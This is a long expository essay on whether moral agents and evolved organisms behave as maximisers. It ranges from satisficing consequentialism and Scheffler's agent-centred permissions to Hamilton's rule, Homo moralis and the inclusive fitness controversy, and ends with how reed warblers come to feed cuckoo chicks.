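In a variation on the pond case, you pass the drowning child on your way to make a donation that will save two lives, but only if you don't stop. Stopping would help the child but save one life fewer, so an impartial maximiser walks on. Many people think you should stop, which suggests that they recognise a duty to rescue the person in front of them that is separate from any duty to do the most good.

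### Settling for less than the best

Satisficing consequentialism replaces "the most good" with "enough good". On one version, an act is right if it achieves some reasonable share, say two thirds, of the largest improvement you could make. If C is unavailable in the table above, the best total is D's 5, and two thirds of that is about 3.3. A scores 4, so a satisficer may choose A or D. If C is available, the threshold rises to 20, two thirds of C's 30, and only C meets it.

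Hurka objects that satisficing ignores how much you would have to sacrifice. If you could save six people by pressing one button or four by pressing another, satisficing lets you press the second, even though pressing the first would be no harder. But if saving people would kill you, the same rule could require you to die for four of the six. *Rethinking Demandingness* goes further and argues that satisficing is no less demanding than maximising.

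The philosopher John Turri mentions another option, which is to count bad consequences for the agent more heavily than bad consequences for others. Suppose the agent's losses count four times over. A then scores −8 + 6 = −2, and nobody has to perform it. But doing nothing scores 0, so if the agent must still maximise this new score, the generous act is forbidden rather than optional.

Samuel Scheffler avoided this in 1982 by proposing that you may give your own good more weight, for instance up to ten times as much. You may then decline A, because the other person's gain is only three times your loss, but you may also perform it. Such a permission does not reduce to maximising a single score, because it allows both acts even though they are not equally good.

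Scheffler's permission creates a new difficulty. If you may let two strangers die to save yourself, and killing is no worse than letting die, you may also kill two strangers to save yourself, which even impartial consequentialism forbids. The permission therefore needs a separate rule against killing. With that rule, this kind of view seems to me closer to what most people believe than satisficing is, but it is far from maximising.

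### A warning from effective altruists

The dispute also arises in practice within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. In his notes on the movement, Michael Nielsen points out that this description is inherently maximising, and that many members advise backing away from the maximising part.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned against maximising in a 2022 essay, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that setting everything else aside to maximise one thing is dangerous unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing, and that effective altruists neither agree on what "good" is nor know how to measure it. He thought most of them were moderate enough in practice to avoid the worst dangers. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose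 founder was a prominent supporter of the movement, he said he would now write that part less reassuringly.

In the table of four acts, the impartial agent prefers D to A by one point. If D also damages trust between neighbours, a harm worth 2 points that the table omits, then D is worth 3 to A's 4 and the agent has chosen the worse act. Small omissions matter because a maximiser will give up any amount of what its function leaves out for a slight gain in what the function includes.

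A maximiser can reply that this is an argument for a better utility function, and for including one's doubts about it in the probabilities. If people who calculate tend to go wrong, the best results will come from following simple rules, such as keeping promises and not harming people for the greater good. Philosophers call this two-level consequentialism, because it separates the standard that makes acts right from the method people should use to choose them. This reply successfully defends the standard, but the maximiser who makes it concedes Karnofsky's practical point. Someone who follows these rules may be hard to distinguish from a decent person who never maximised anything.

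### Is everyone a maximiser?

One objection is that the economists' permissive definition counts anyone who chooses consistently as a maximiser, including a person who stops for the drowning child. That person's utility function would rank rescuing nearby children very highly.

When choices involve risk, consistency takes more than avoiding circular preferences. The standard result comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944, and requires four things:

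- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it prefers C to A and A to B, it prefers C to B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The same holds for any other odds and any other third option.
- Continuity: if it prefers C to A and A to nothing, then some gamble between C and nothing is exactly as good to it as A for certain.

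An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function u. Continuity also lets us measure u. If we set u(C) to 1 and u(nothing) to 0, then u(A) is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that yields C with probability p and nothing otherwise. Under the formulas above, u(A) is 4/30, or about 13%, for the impartial agent and 1/20, or 5%, for the partial altruist with a weight of one half. Both prefer C to A and A to nothing, so we can tell that their weights differ only from their choices involving risk.

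Helpers can break these conditions for good reasons. Suppose a parent with one sweet and two children doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. This violates independence, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. An economist can restore consistency by treating "gets the sweet after a fair toss" and "gets the sweet because the parent chose" as different outcomes. The parent then counts as a maximiser, but only because the economist redefined the outcomes after seeing the choice.

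Even when the representation fits without such help, it shows only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising utility. The reference article *Decision Theory* describes expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Kim Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, takes economists' models to describe people's choices in important and familiar situations, not their thinking. Biologists use nearly the same mathematics for salmon, which put all their resources into one spawning and die, without weighing the alternatives. The strategy suits the river because ancestors that held back resources for a second spawning left fewer young, whereas an economist's agent does well because it can respond intelligently to its own situation.

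The person at the pond may therefore be a maximiser in the as-if sense. But she may have jumped in without comparing anything, and if she did compare, the function that fits her choice is not the impartial one. The objection shows that "maximiser" is too broad to distinguish her from the agent who walks on.

### Can the assumption be wrong?

Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, argues that the assumption of utility maximisation is strictly unfalsifiable, because utility is unobservable and no evidence can prove that a person was not maximising it. If someone takes $4 when $5 is on offer, an economist can suppose that she enjoys losing or enjoys seeing others win. If a diner orders steak one day and fish the next, the economist can suppose that he saw a report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson does not call the assumption a tautology, since people might not be maximising anything.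 He also accepts that unfalsifiable assumptions can be useful in science, but he argues that this one explains very little about why people act.

The charge is fair against the bare claim that everyone maximises something, but not against a particular function with a fixed list of outcomes. If someone chooses B over doing nothing, knowing what B will do, her choice refutes the claim that she gives the other person's welfare a weight between 0 and 1. But as Sterelny points out, even a fixed function may explain little. In some societies, parents prefer sons even when women are scarce. A model that gives parents a strong preference for sons would fit their behaviour without explaining why they have that preference.

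Hodgson also argues that utility maximisation is incompatible with altruism, because altruism can leave the altruist worse off, while a maximiser never willingly accepts a loss of utility. In his view, a helper whose utility increases by helping is still serving himself.

This argument conflates two meanings of utility, the agent's own welfare and its ranking of outcomes. When the impartial agent performs A, its own welfare falls by 2 and its utility rises by 4. The rise means only that it ranks the outcome above doing nothing, and it has still lost 2 units of welfare. Hodgson's argument is stronger against economists who explain giving by a "warm glow", a pleasant feeling that the giver gets in return. If people gave only for that feeling, they would be serving themselves. He also doubts that people have stable rankings at all. In his view, a parent who dives into a river after a child acts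 from a mix of urgent emotions and finds the reasons afterwards. That is a claim about psychology, and it could be true even if the parent's choices fitted a utility function perfectly.

### Motives behind the formulas

An agent can help without valuing its partner's welfare at all. Clavien and Chapuisat discuss a function from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), who call the agent that has it *Homo moralis*:

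u = (1 − k) × (own payoff, given what the partner does) + k × (own payoff if the partner did the same).

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if everyone acted as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 11 if both help and 5 if both refuse, while a lone refuser gets 20 and a lone helper gets nothing. If the partner helps, helping scores 11 and refusing scores 20(1 − k) + 5k, or 20 − 15k. Helping is therefore better when k is above 0.6, and at those values it is also better when the partner refuses.

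A partial altruist behaves the same way if the weight w it gives its partner's payoff is high enough. With a partner who helps, it scores 11 + 11w for helping and 20 for refusing, so it helps if w is more than 9/11, or about 0.82. Above that weight, it also helps a partner who refuses. Someone who watched only this game could not tell whether a player who always helps values the partner's welfare or follows a version of the golden rule. Clavien and Chapuisat conclude that telling such utility functions apart requires comparing behaviour across many kinds of situation.

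The difference matters because, on their account, only one of the two players is psychologically altruistic. They require a genuine concern for particular individuals, and do not count a desire to follow the golden rule or serve the common good. An impartial consequentialist who wants the highest total welfare, no matter whose it is, is therefore not a psychological altruist. The formula s + o applies equally well to a consequentialist who cares about each person for that person's own sake and adds up the benefits only because she cannot help everyone.

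A formula can still narrow down the possible motives. Clavien and Chapuisat think that few mechanisms other than indiscriminate empathy or a real desire to help could lead someone to give weight to a partner's welfare in every kind of interaction, whoever the partner is. But they doubt that such a person would have done well in evolution, because less cooperative partners would exploit her. In Alger and Weibull's model, players cannot see each other's utility functions but know how likely they are to meet their own type. *Homo moralis*, with k equal to a measure of that likelihood, is the function that no rival can displace. The pure egoist survives only if partners meet entirely at random.

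Clavien and Chapuisat infer that people can be psychologically altruistic, but that this altruism evolved mainly towards those who contributed to the altruist's own fitness, such as children, romantic partners and long-term cooperators. They argue that a parent who loves a child will probably look after it more reliably than one who calculates the benefit to herself. Their inference is plausible, but the model gives it little direct support. The winning function contains no term for the partner's welfare, and Clavien and Chapuisat acknowledge that the behaviour it describes could come from calculation, trust in like-minded people or a sincere wish to contribute. Their case for love depends on what makes parents reliable, which the model does not address.

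## When natural selection makes organisms look like maximisers

The partial altruist described above adds a fraction of its partner's payoff to its own and picks the act with the higher total. In the simplest models of social evolution, organisms evolve to behave exactly as this agent would, with the fraction equal to relatedness, but without calculating anything. This is as-if maximisation, and these models are the main theoretical reason for expecting evolution to produce it. But the match depends on the effects of different individuals' acts being additive. When they are not, selection can eliminate altruism even though two partial altruists could settle on helping each other.

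### Deriving Hamilton's rule

In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (2016), the philosophers Okasha and Martens start with a very large population that reproduces asexually. Each individual is either altruistic or selfish, and inherits its type from its parent. In every generation the individuals pair up. An altruist reduces its own number of offspring by c and increases its partner's by b, while a selfish individual does neither. The table shows how each individual's number of offspring changes from the shared baseline.

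| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | b − c | −c |
| Selfish | b | 0 |

With the same partner, a selfish individual always does better than an altruist, by c. If pairs form at random, altruists therefore die out. They can spread only if they meet other altruists more often than selfish individuals do. Relatedness, r, measures the difference:

r = Pr(partner is an altruist | actor is an altruist) − Pr(partner is an altruist | actor is selfish),

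where the vertical bar means "given that". If pairs form at random, r is 0, and if each type meets only its own, r is 1. Biologists used to calculate r from family trees, which gives a half for full siblings and a quarter for a grandchild. The definition by probabilities is more general, because altruists can come together in other ways. Hamilton wrote in 1975, in a passage that Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, quotes, that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are relatives, because they recognise one another or because the same gene also affects their choice of habitat.

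Every altruist pays c, and it receives b whenever its partner is an altruist too. The average gains of the two types are therefore

altruists: b × Pr(partner is an altruist | actor is an altruist) − c

selfish: b × Pr(partner is an altruist | actor is selfish).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rb − c. Altruists have more offspring than selfish individuals exactly when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. If p is the altruists' share of the population and w is the average fitness, that share changes in one generation by

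Δp = p(1 − p)(rb − c) / w.

Whether altruists spread depends only on the sign of rb − c. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change slow when either type is rare.

Suppose b is 3, c is 1, r is a half and the baseline is 10 offspring, and that one individual in five is an altruist. Altruists then meet altruists 60% of the time, and selfish individuals meet them 10% of the time. Altruists average 10 − 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 10.8 offspring and selfish individuals 10 + 3 × 0.1 = 10.3, for an overall average of 10.4. The altruists' share rises from 20% to 0.2 × 10.8 / 10.4, or 20.8%. Since b, c and r stay the same, their share keeps rising until no selfish individuals remain. Helping is still strongly altruistic, because an altruist would have had one more offspring if it alone had refused to help.

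### A utility function that matches selection

Okasha and Martens then replace the inherited types with two rational players who each choose whether to help. Game theorists predict that such players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. If the equilibria under some utility function match the outcomes of selection, evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising that function.

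A player's own number of offspring fails this test. Players who care about nothing else both refuse, whatever the values of b and r, although selection favours altruists whenever rb > c. Now let each player maximise its own payoff plus r times its partner's. With the same numbers as before, the utilities are

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | (1 + r)(b − c) = 3 | rb − c = 0.5 |
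| Refuse | b − rc = 2.5 | 0 |

Helping scores 0.5 more than refusing in both columns, and the difference is always rb − c. Such players therefore help when rb > c and refuse when rb < c, whatever their partner does, which is also what selection favours.

Okasha and Martens call this utility function inclusive fitness, although it differs slightly from Hamilton's 1964 definition, which leaves out any help received from others. On his definition, helping scores rb − c and refusing scores 0, whatever the partner does. The version in the table counts some help twice, but this adds the same amount to both entries in a column, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

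Other functions pass the test too. In 1979 the biologist Alan Grafen proposed

r × (own payoff if the partner did the same) + (1 − r) × (own payoff, given what the partner does).

This is the *Homo moralis* utility function from above, with k equal to r. If the partner helps, it gives 2 for helping and 1.5 for refusing. If the partner refuses, it gives 0.5 for helping and 0 for refusing. Helping is again ahead by 0.5 in both cases. As before, a biologist cannot tell from behaviour in this one game which of the two functions an organism appears to maximise.

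### When benefits do not add up

Two animals that dig a burrow together may dig more than twice as much as one animal alone, or they may get in each other's way. Okasha and Martens allow for both possibilities by adding an amount d, which can be positive or negative, to each altruist's payoff when two altruists meet.

Let b be 3, c be 2, r be a half and d be 0.4. Without the bonus, altruists would trail selfish individuals by 0.5, since rb − c = 1.5 − 2. An altruist receives the bonus whenever it meets another altruist, and the probability of that is r + (1 − r)p, or 0.5 + 0.5p. The altruists' average lead over selfish individuals is therefore

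−0.5 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5p) = −0.3 + 0.2p.

Since p cannot be more than 1, the altruists always trail by at least 0.1, so selection eliminates them however common they are at the start.

Agents who maximise their own payoff plus half their partner's could reach a different outcome. The table gives their utilities and, below them, the utilities of agents who maximise Grafen's function.

| Utility function | If the partner helps | If the partner refuses |
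|---|---|---|
| Own payoff plus half the partner's | Help 2.1, refuse 2.0 | Help −0.5, refuse 0 |
| Grafen's 1979 function | Help 1.4, refuse 1.5 | Help −0.3, refuse 0 |

When two altruists help each other, each has a payoff of 3 − 2 + 0.4 = 1.4. Inclusive fitness adds half the partner's payoff, giving 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1. An individual who refuses to help a helper gets 3 and leaves the partner with −2, so the refuser's inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 = 2.0. Mutual help is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although selection would not preserve it. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, so inclusive-fitness maximisers might behave as selection favours, but their utility function does not guarantee it.

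With Grafen's function, refusing a helper scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and helping one scores 1.4. Refusing scores higher whatever the partner does, which agrees with selection. Suppose a few selfish individuals live in a population of altruists. Because r is a half, half of their partners are selfish too, so they average 1.5 while the altruists around them average 1.4. Grafen's function gets the right answer because it uses the same calculation. The inclusive-fitness agent instead assumes that its partner will keep helping. Refusing would gain it 1.6 but reduce its partner's payoff by 3.4. Half of that loss is 1.7, which is more than the gain, so the agent keeps helping.

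The match also holds when neither type replaces the other. Let c be 1 and d be −0.8, with b and r as before. The altruists' lead is then 0.1 − 0.4p, so they spread when rare, decline when common, and settle at 25% of the population. At equilibrium, agents with Grafen's function each help with a probability of 25%, the same as the altruists' share, whereas inclusive-fitness maximisers help with a probability of about 42%.

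Selection can lead individuals to act as a maximiser would and still leave them all worse off than they could have been. In the game with the bonus of 0.4, every individual in the final population gets 0, but each would get 1.4 if all were altruists. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, therefore separates the claim that evolved individuals act as maximisers from the claim that nature does. The first claim can be true of a population even when the second is false.

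Biologists can keep a version of Hamilton's rule that holds with or without a bonus. They fit a linear regression to the fitness of many individuals and use its slopes to define an average benefit B and an average cost C. Altruists then spread exactly when rB > C. In the losing case above, B is about 3.15 and C about 1.85 when a tenth of the population are altruists, but 3.25 and 1.75 when nine tenths are. The rule correctly predicts decline both times. But an organism that maximised a quantity built from B and C would have a goal that changed whenever gene frequencies did, and Okasha and Martens point out that such a goal explains nothing. A biologist can therefore know that Hamilton's rule is true without knowing what, if anything, the animals appear to maximise.

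### Why similar partners matter

Decision theorists have two ways of calculating an act's expected utility. In Leonard Savage's method, the agent weights the act's utility in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, regardless of which act the agent performs. Richard Jeffrey's method uses the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act. Skyrms observed that biologists calculate a strategy's fitness by Savage's method when individuals pair at random, but have to use Jeffrey's when they do not.

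The two methods can disagree sharply. In one of Skyrms's examples, clones play a game with these payoffs:

| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2 | 7 |
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |

Each clone always meets its own type, so cooperators score 3 and defectors 2, and cooperation spreads. But a player who takes the partner's choice as given will defect, because defecting scores 7 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. Adding the partner's payoff to the player's own, as seems right when r is 1, also gives the wrong result. Mutual cooperation then scores 6 but defecting on a cooperator scores 8, which implies that the population will end up as a mixture of cooperators and defectors. In the notation above, this game has a d of −3.

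Selection matches Jeffrey's method because the fitness of a type is an average over all individuals of that type, and their partners tend to be of the same type. A single animal that switched from cooperating to defecting would not make its partner switch. Many philosophers think a rational agent should consider only what its act would cause, and such an agent would defect even against its own clone. Evolved cooperators can therefore behave like maximisers by Jeffrey's standard but like poor choosers by the more usual causal standard.

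Skyrms defines Hamilton's adjustment for relatedness as the difference between the two calculations. When nearly all the clones cooperate, a rare defector has an expected payoff of 7 by Savage's method. The correct adjustment is −5, so its fitness is 2. He argues that inclusive fitness, calculated properly, is another way of reaching the same figure as ordinary expected fitness.

### What if everyone did the same?

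In the models so far, selection acts directly on helping. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull 2012) instead models individuals who inherit a utility function and choose their own acts. Their payoffs, not their utilities, determine how many descendants they have.

Almost any continuous utility function can compete in this model. The types that turn out to matter range from *Homo oeconomicus*, who maximises its own payoff, to *Homo kantiensis*, who does whatever would give the highest payoff if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull named the second type after Immanuel Kant, who held that you should act only on a principle you could will everyone to follow. *Homo moralis* lies in between, with weight k on the Kantian goal and the rest on its own payoff. Under some technical conditions, the stable k is the measure of like meeting like mentioned earlier, which for relatives is r.

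Selection favours the Kantian term because mutants sometimes meet each other, not because the principle is noble. A rare mutant with a new way of behaving meets another such mutant in a share k of its encounters, and in those encounters its partner really does behave as it does. A population of *Homo moralis* with the right k already behaves in the way that is best for such a mutant, so the mutant can equal the residents' payoff but cannot exceed it. In Skyrms's clone game, k is 1, so a mutant's partner always behaves as it does.

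*Homo moralis* need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions set out earlier. Suppose two players each choose the left or right of two food patches, and each gets 1 if they choose different patches and 0 if they choose the same one. *Homo kantiensis* expects 0 from always going left, since everyone would go left, and likewise 0 from always going right. It expects a half from tossing a coin, because two players who both toss coins choose different patches half the time. It therefore prefers a gamble between the two acts to either act, although it likes the acts equally. This violates independence, much as the parent with one sweet did. Natural selection can thus favour an agent that always maximises a well-defined function of its strategy but is not an expected-utility maximiser in the standard sense.

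### Groups, neighbours and rivals

In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) account for where animals live, which models of pairs of players in an enormous population leave out. Their animals live on separate patches, each with room for a fixed number of adults. Offspring either stay on the patch where they were born or go to another, then compete for the places of adults that have died. The adults' interactions can involve many moves, and each individual's behaviour can depend on what it has learned about the others.

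Lehmann and colleagues looked for a goal that individuals would appear to maximise in a population that no mutant can invade, but found no simple one that works in general. Whether a mutant gene invades depends on how fast it multiplies over many generations while it is still rare. During that time, its carriers have offspring that stay on the patch and meet one another, and how many do so depends partly on how the gene makes them behave. Neither of two goals from the existing literature matches uninvadability in every case. One is an individual's own fitness plus a weighted share of its neighbours' fitness, and the other is its average fitness given how often neighbours share its strategy.

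The analysis is simpler under weak selection, where a mutation makes only a small difference to its carriers. Biologists can then calculate how closely neighbours are related as if selection were not acting, and treat the result as fixed. Individuals in an uninvadable population behave as if maximising a mixture of self-interest, group interest and local rivalry. Self-interest is the individual's own payoff. Group interest is what the group would get if everyone in it did the same, which is the Kantian idea again. Local rivalry is the difference between the individual's payoff and its neighbours' payoffs.

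Neighbours are rivals when their offspring compete for the same few places. If an animal helps its neighbour to raise three more young, some of them may later take places from the animal's own young or from those of its other relatives. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, discuss such losses as cancellation effects and conclude that helping can evolve only if animals are more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with. Organisms shaped by this kind of selection may behave as if being ahead of their neighbours mattered. An impartial maximiser would see no value in being ahead, but would count the displaced young as a loss whoever their parents were.

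### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson questioned the value of inclusive fitness in an article in *Nature*. (Edward Wilson is not the David Sloan Wilson who introduced weak altruism.) Woodford (2019) reports in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that the article drew several highly critical replies, one of them with 137 signatories. Part of this wide-ranging dispute is about whether organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness.

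Fieldworkers have long assumed that organisms act as if maximising their inclusive fitness. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, offered what he called the first fully explicit argument for this assumption. He modelled changes in gene frequency and, separately, a single decision-maker who starts with correct beliefs about the probabilities, updates them on new information and picks the act with the highest average payoff. He then proved links between the two models. For instance, if no feasible mutation can spread, each individual in the population acts in the way that maximises its inclusive fitness. Unlike most earlier derivations, his allows many kinds of social act at once, with different effects on different relatives.

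Grafen's proof assumes that the effects of different acts add up, and that they depend only on the actor and not, say, on how well the recipient can use the help. It also assumes that all individuals face the same range of problems and that their fitness does not depend on how common each type is. Grafen says that additivity is not realistic in general. He defends it partly because biologists can often treat small effects as additive even when large ones are not.

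Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Edward Wilson replied in 2013 that evolution does not in general maximise inclusive fitness "or any other quantity". Okasha and Martens, who quote them, agree about inclusive fitness but think the rest of the claim goes too far, because organisms in their own game with the bonus do behave as if they were maximising Grafen's 1979 function. They leave open whether this result extends to larger groups, more realistic genetics or cases in which relatedness changes as the population evolves. Paternotte applied their method to further kinds of interaction and concluded that there is probably no function that works for all of them.

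Grafen answered in a paper with Samuel Levin. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, object that Okasha and Martens did not use Hamilton's definition, since they added the partner's whole payoff and not just the part that the actor caused. They would compare an individual with one that behaves as the rest of the population does, and add r times the difference its behaviour makes to its partner. In a population of altruists with a bonus of 0.4, helping then scores 1.4 and refusing scores

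3 + 0.5 × (−2 − 1.4) = 1.3.

The new definition does not remove the disagreement, because helping is still ahead by 0.1 and selfish individuals can still invade.

Levin and Grafen's second proposal matters more. Okasha and Martens allow only individuals who always help and individuals who never do. Levin and Grafen also allow every mixture, so that a mutant might behave like the others most of the time and refuse only now and then. Suppose a mutant among altruists refuses on a fraction e of occasions, independently of what its partner does. Its average payoff differs from the altruists' by

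−0.1e + 0.2e².

The first term is the loss from refusing a partner who helps, after counting the effect on related mutants. The second comes from the occasions when two mutants meet and both refuse. A mutant that refuses a tenth of the time (e = 0.1) trails by 0.008 and disappears, while one that always refuses leads by 0.1 and spreads. The break-even point is e = 0.5, so a population of altruists can resist every mutant that refuses less than half the time but gives way to one that refuses more often.

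Among altruists, then, inclusive fitness correctly predicts whether selection favours a small change in behaviour, but it is wrong about large ones. In a selfish population it is right about both. Mutants that help lose out whether they help occasionally or always, and inclusive-fitness maximisers would also refuse to help a partner who refuses. If mutations were small, selection would keep the population at whichever extreme it had already reached, but this would not explain how altruism first evolved from selfishness. For altruism to evolve there, the partners would have to be more closely related, the benefit would have to be larger, or the circumstances would have to change in some other way.

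How often evolution works in small steps is an empirical question. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Birch gives the example of an animal that makes an alarm call with probability q, and a mutant whose probability is very slightly higher. He agrees with critics that inclusive fitness rests on assumptions that real populations often violate, but thinks small differences like this one justify using it as an approximation. Levin and Grafen add that most behaviour depends on circumstances, so related mutants will seldom deviate on the same occasion. They admit that their argument for this rests partly on intuition, and their proofs cover only organisms with a single set of genes. The defence seems plausible for how readily a vervet calls, which could change by degrees, but weaker for a gene that switches a whole pattern of behaviour on or off.

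Defenders also argue that inclusive fitness is useful to biologists in practice. Average number of offspring, including those due to help from others, predicts changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. But it depends on how other individuals behave, whereas inclusive fitness counts only the effects of the actor's own behaviour. For this reason Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, argue that studying social behaviour would be more or less impossible without inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* makes a similar defence against recent papers by Fromhage and colleagues, who argue that inclusive fitness fails to predict adaptive behaviour and cannot explain extreme altruism such as that of sterile termite workers. Much of this defence is compatible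 with the critics' mathematics, because an approximation can be indispensable in the field without being a theorem.

### Is there a general Hamilton's rule?

Biologists disagree about Hamilton's rule as well as about what organisms maximise. Van Veelen and colleagues trace the disagreement about the rule to the meaning of cost and benefit. If biologists estimate these by fitting a straight line, as with B and C above, the rule always gives the right direction of change. If they compare an individual's fitness with what it would have been had it acted differently, the rule can be wrong. People who call the rule universal and people who say it almost never holds may therefore be talking about different quantities.

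The economist Matthijs van Veelen has since proposed a way to settle the matter. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a whole family of rules, one for each way in which fitness might depend on an individual's own behaviour and its partner's. For the game with a bonus, the appropriate rule is

r × b + (r + (1 − r)p) × d > c.

With b = 3, c = 2, r = 1/2 and d = 0.4, altruism spreads under this rule if −0.3 + 0.2p is above zero, as before. The advantage over B and C is that b, c and d stay the same as the population changes, and only the probability of meeting another altruist varies. The biologist David Queller had proposed an equivalent rule in 1985. If d is 0, the rule reduces to rb > c.

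Van Veelen mainly argues that a rule can always be right and still be uninformative. Biologists could write a rule for helping that doesn't mention a partner, by putting every effect of relatedness into a single "cost" to the altruist. That rule would also always predict the direction of selection correctly, but nobody uses it, because it doesn't show why helping spreads. He thinks using rB > C when there is a bonus is the same kind of mistake. In his view, biologists should stop testing whether Hamilton's rule holds and find out how fitness depends on behaviour in the species they study.

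A favourable commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that the method cannot predict the outcome of selection, which biologists must specify before applying the method. The family of rules also does not settle what organisms appear to maximise, because a correct account of how genes spread need not identify a goal for the animals that carry them. Van Veelen's rule, the rule with B and C, and a direct count of offspring all show that altruism disappears in the game with the bonus. Whether the surviving animals look like maximisers of inclusive fitness depends on which mutants they competed with.

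## How evolved helpers work: cues and rules in place of calculation

A reed warbler usually raises its own inclusive fitness by feeding the chicks in its nest, but it doesn't need to know anything about fitness. It needs only a habit of feeding whatever chicks are in its nest, which mostly benefited its ancestors' own young. Tooby and Cosmides argue that all organisms, including humans, work this way, a claim about the process behind behaviour and not its results.

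### Why fitness cannot guide an act

An animal receives its genes at conception, before it meets any of the situations in which it will have to act. Those genes are common because the designs they build did well, on average, in the situations that earlier generations met. If a leopard appears tonight, selection cannot fit a monkey's response to that particular leopard, and the encounter can only affect which designs become common later. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, therefore conclude that behaviour comes from inherited mechanisms and the surroundings they respond to, not directly from selection.

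Complex mechanisms evolve slowly because they depend on many genes, each of which takes many generations to spread. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that the last 50,000 human generations therefore matter about a hundred times as much as the last 500 in shaping such mechanisms, so a mechanism can be well suited to conditions that have since disappeared.

The animal also cannot use fitness itself as a guide. When a monkey decides whether to share its food, the effect on its number of descendants lies years ahead. It can only detect cues, perceptible signs that tended to go with higher or lower fitness among its ancestors. Sweetness, for example, went with calories, and darkness with a greater risk of ambush. Other cues are less obvious. Rats will eat an unfamiliar food if they have smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not if they have smelled it only elsewhere on its body, presumably because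 the smell on the mouth is better evidence that a rat has eaten the food and survived.

Selection can therefore favour mechanisms that connect cues to acts, or to goals that an animal can tell it has reached. Tooby and Cosmides give "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as likely examples.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that no general device could work out the fitness-maximising act in all circumstances, though they accept that such a device would displace every rival if it existed. Their example comes from Israeli kibbutzim, collective communities where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and, as adults, showed little sexual interest in one another. Among our ancestors, growing up with someone was good evidence of being their sibling, so a mechanism that reduced sexual interest in childhood companions helped to prevent inbreeding. On the kibbutz, the same cue ruled out suitable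 partners. Every cue goes with the opposite outcome in some possible environment, so a rule that had to work in all of them could not rely on any cue and could only guess. Learning doesn't remove the problem, because a learner needs cues to tell success from failure.

This argument rules out a device that works everywhere, but not one that works in most of the environments a species actually meets, and as-if maximisation requires only the latter. Tooby and Cosmides also suggest that probably no computational system could have "maximise your fitness" as a goal. That seems too strong, since a person could set out to have as many descendants as possible and keep count, though they would still have trouble knowing which acts would achieve it. Hardly anyone tries. The Hutterites, a North American religious community, have averaged more than ten children per family, but Tooby and Cosmides observe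 that few outsiders have shown any wish to copy them.

### Feeding whatever is in the nest

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs and young out of the nest soon after it hatches, and the warblers feed it until it is several times their size.

Experiments by Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies in the 1990s showed how a cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to feed it. Reed warblers adjust how much food they bring according to the total area of open mouths they see and the rate of begging calls they hear. In a normal brood, both rise with the chicks' hunger, so together they give a fair estimate of how much food the nest needs. A cuckoo has only one mouth, but it compensates by calling as fast as a whole brood. When the researchers put a single blackbird chick of similar size in the nest, the warblers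 brought it less food than they bring to a cuckoo, but they brought it more when a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's calls.

Under the warblers' rule, the parents respond to the chicks' mouths and calls. Their nervous systems combine these cues into something like an estimate of need, which sets how hard they work. The rule includes no check on whose chick it is, because in most nests the chick is the parents' own.

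Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, but in 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem explained why a similar check on chicks could do more harm than good. Suppose parents learned what their young look like from their first brood and rejected any later chicks that looked different. Parents with a cuckoo in their first nest would learn the wrong appearance and reject their own chicks for the rest of their lives.

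Some invented numbers show how this can tip the balance. A pair breeds in three seasons and raises three young from each nest without a cuckoo, and one nest in twenty gets a cuckoo. If the parents feed whatever is in the nest, they raise 3 × 3 × 0.95 = 8.55 young on average. Now suppose they learn from their first brood, and that throwing out a later cuckoo leaves time to raise one replacement chick. If the first nest had no cuckoo, they raise

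3 + 2 × (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1) = 8.8 young.

If the first brood did have a cuckoo, the hosts raise none. The average is 0.95 × 8.8 = 8.36, so the indiscriminate rule does better. The result could be different with more cuckoos, or if hosts could recognise chicks without relying on the first brood. Some Australian hosts do abandon cuckoo chicks or throw them out.

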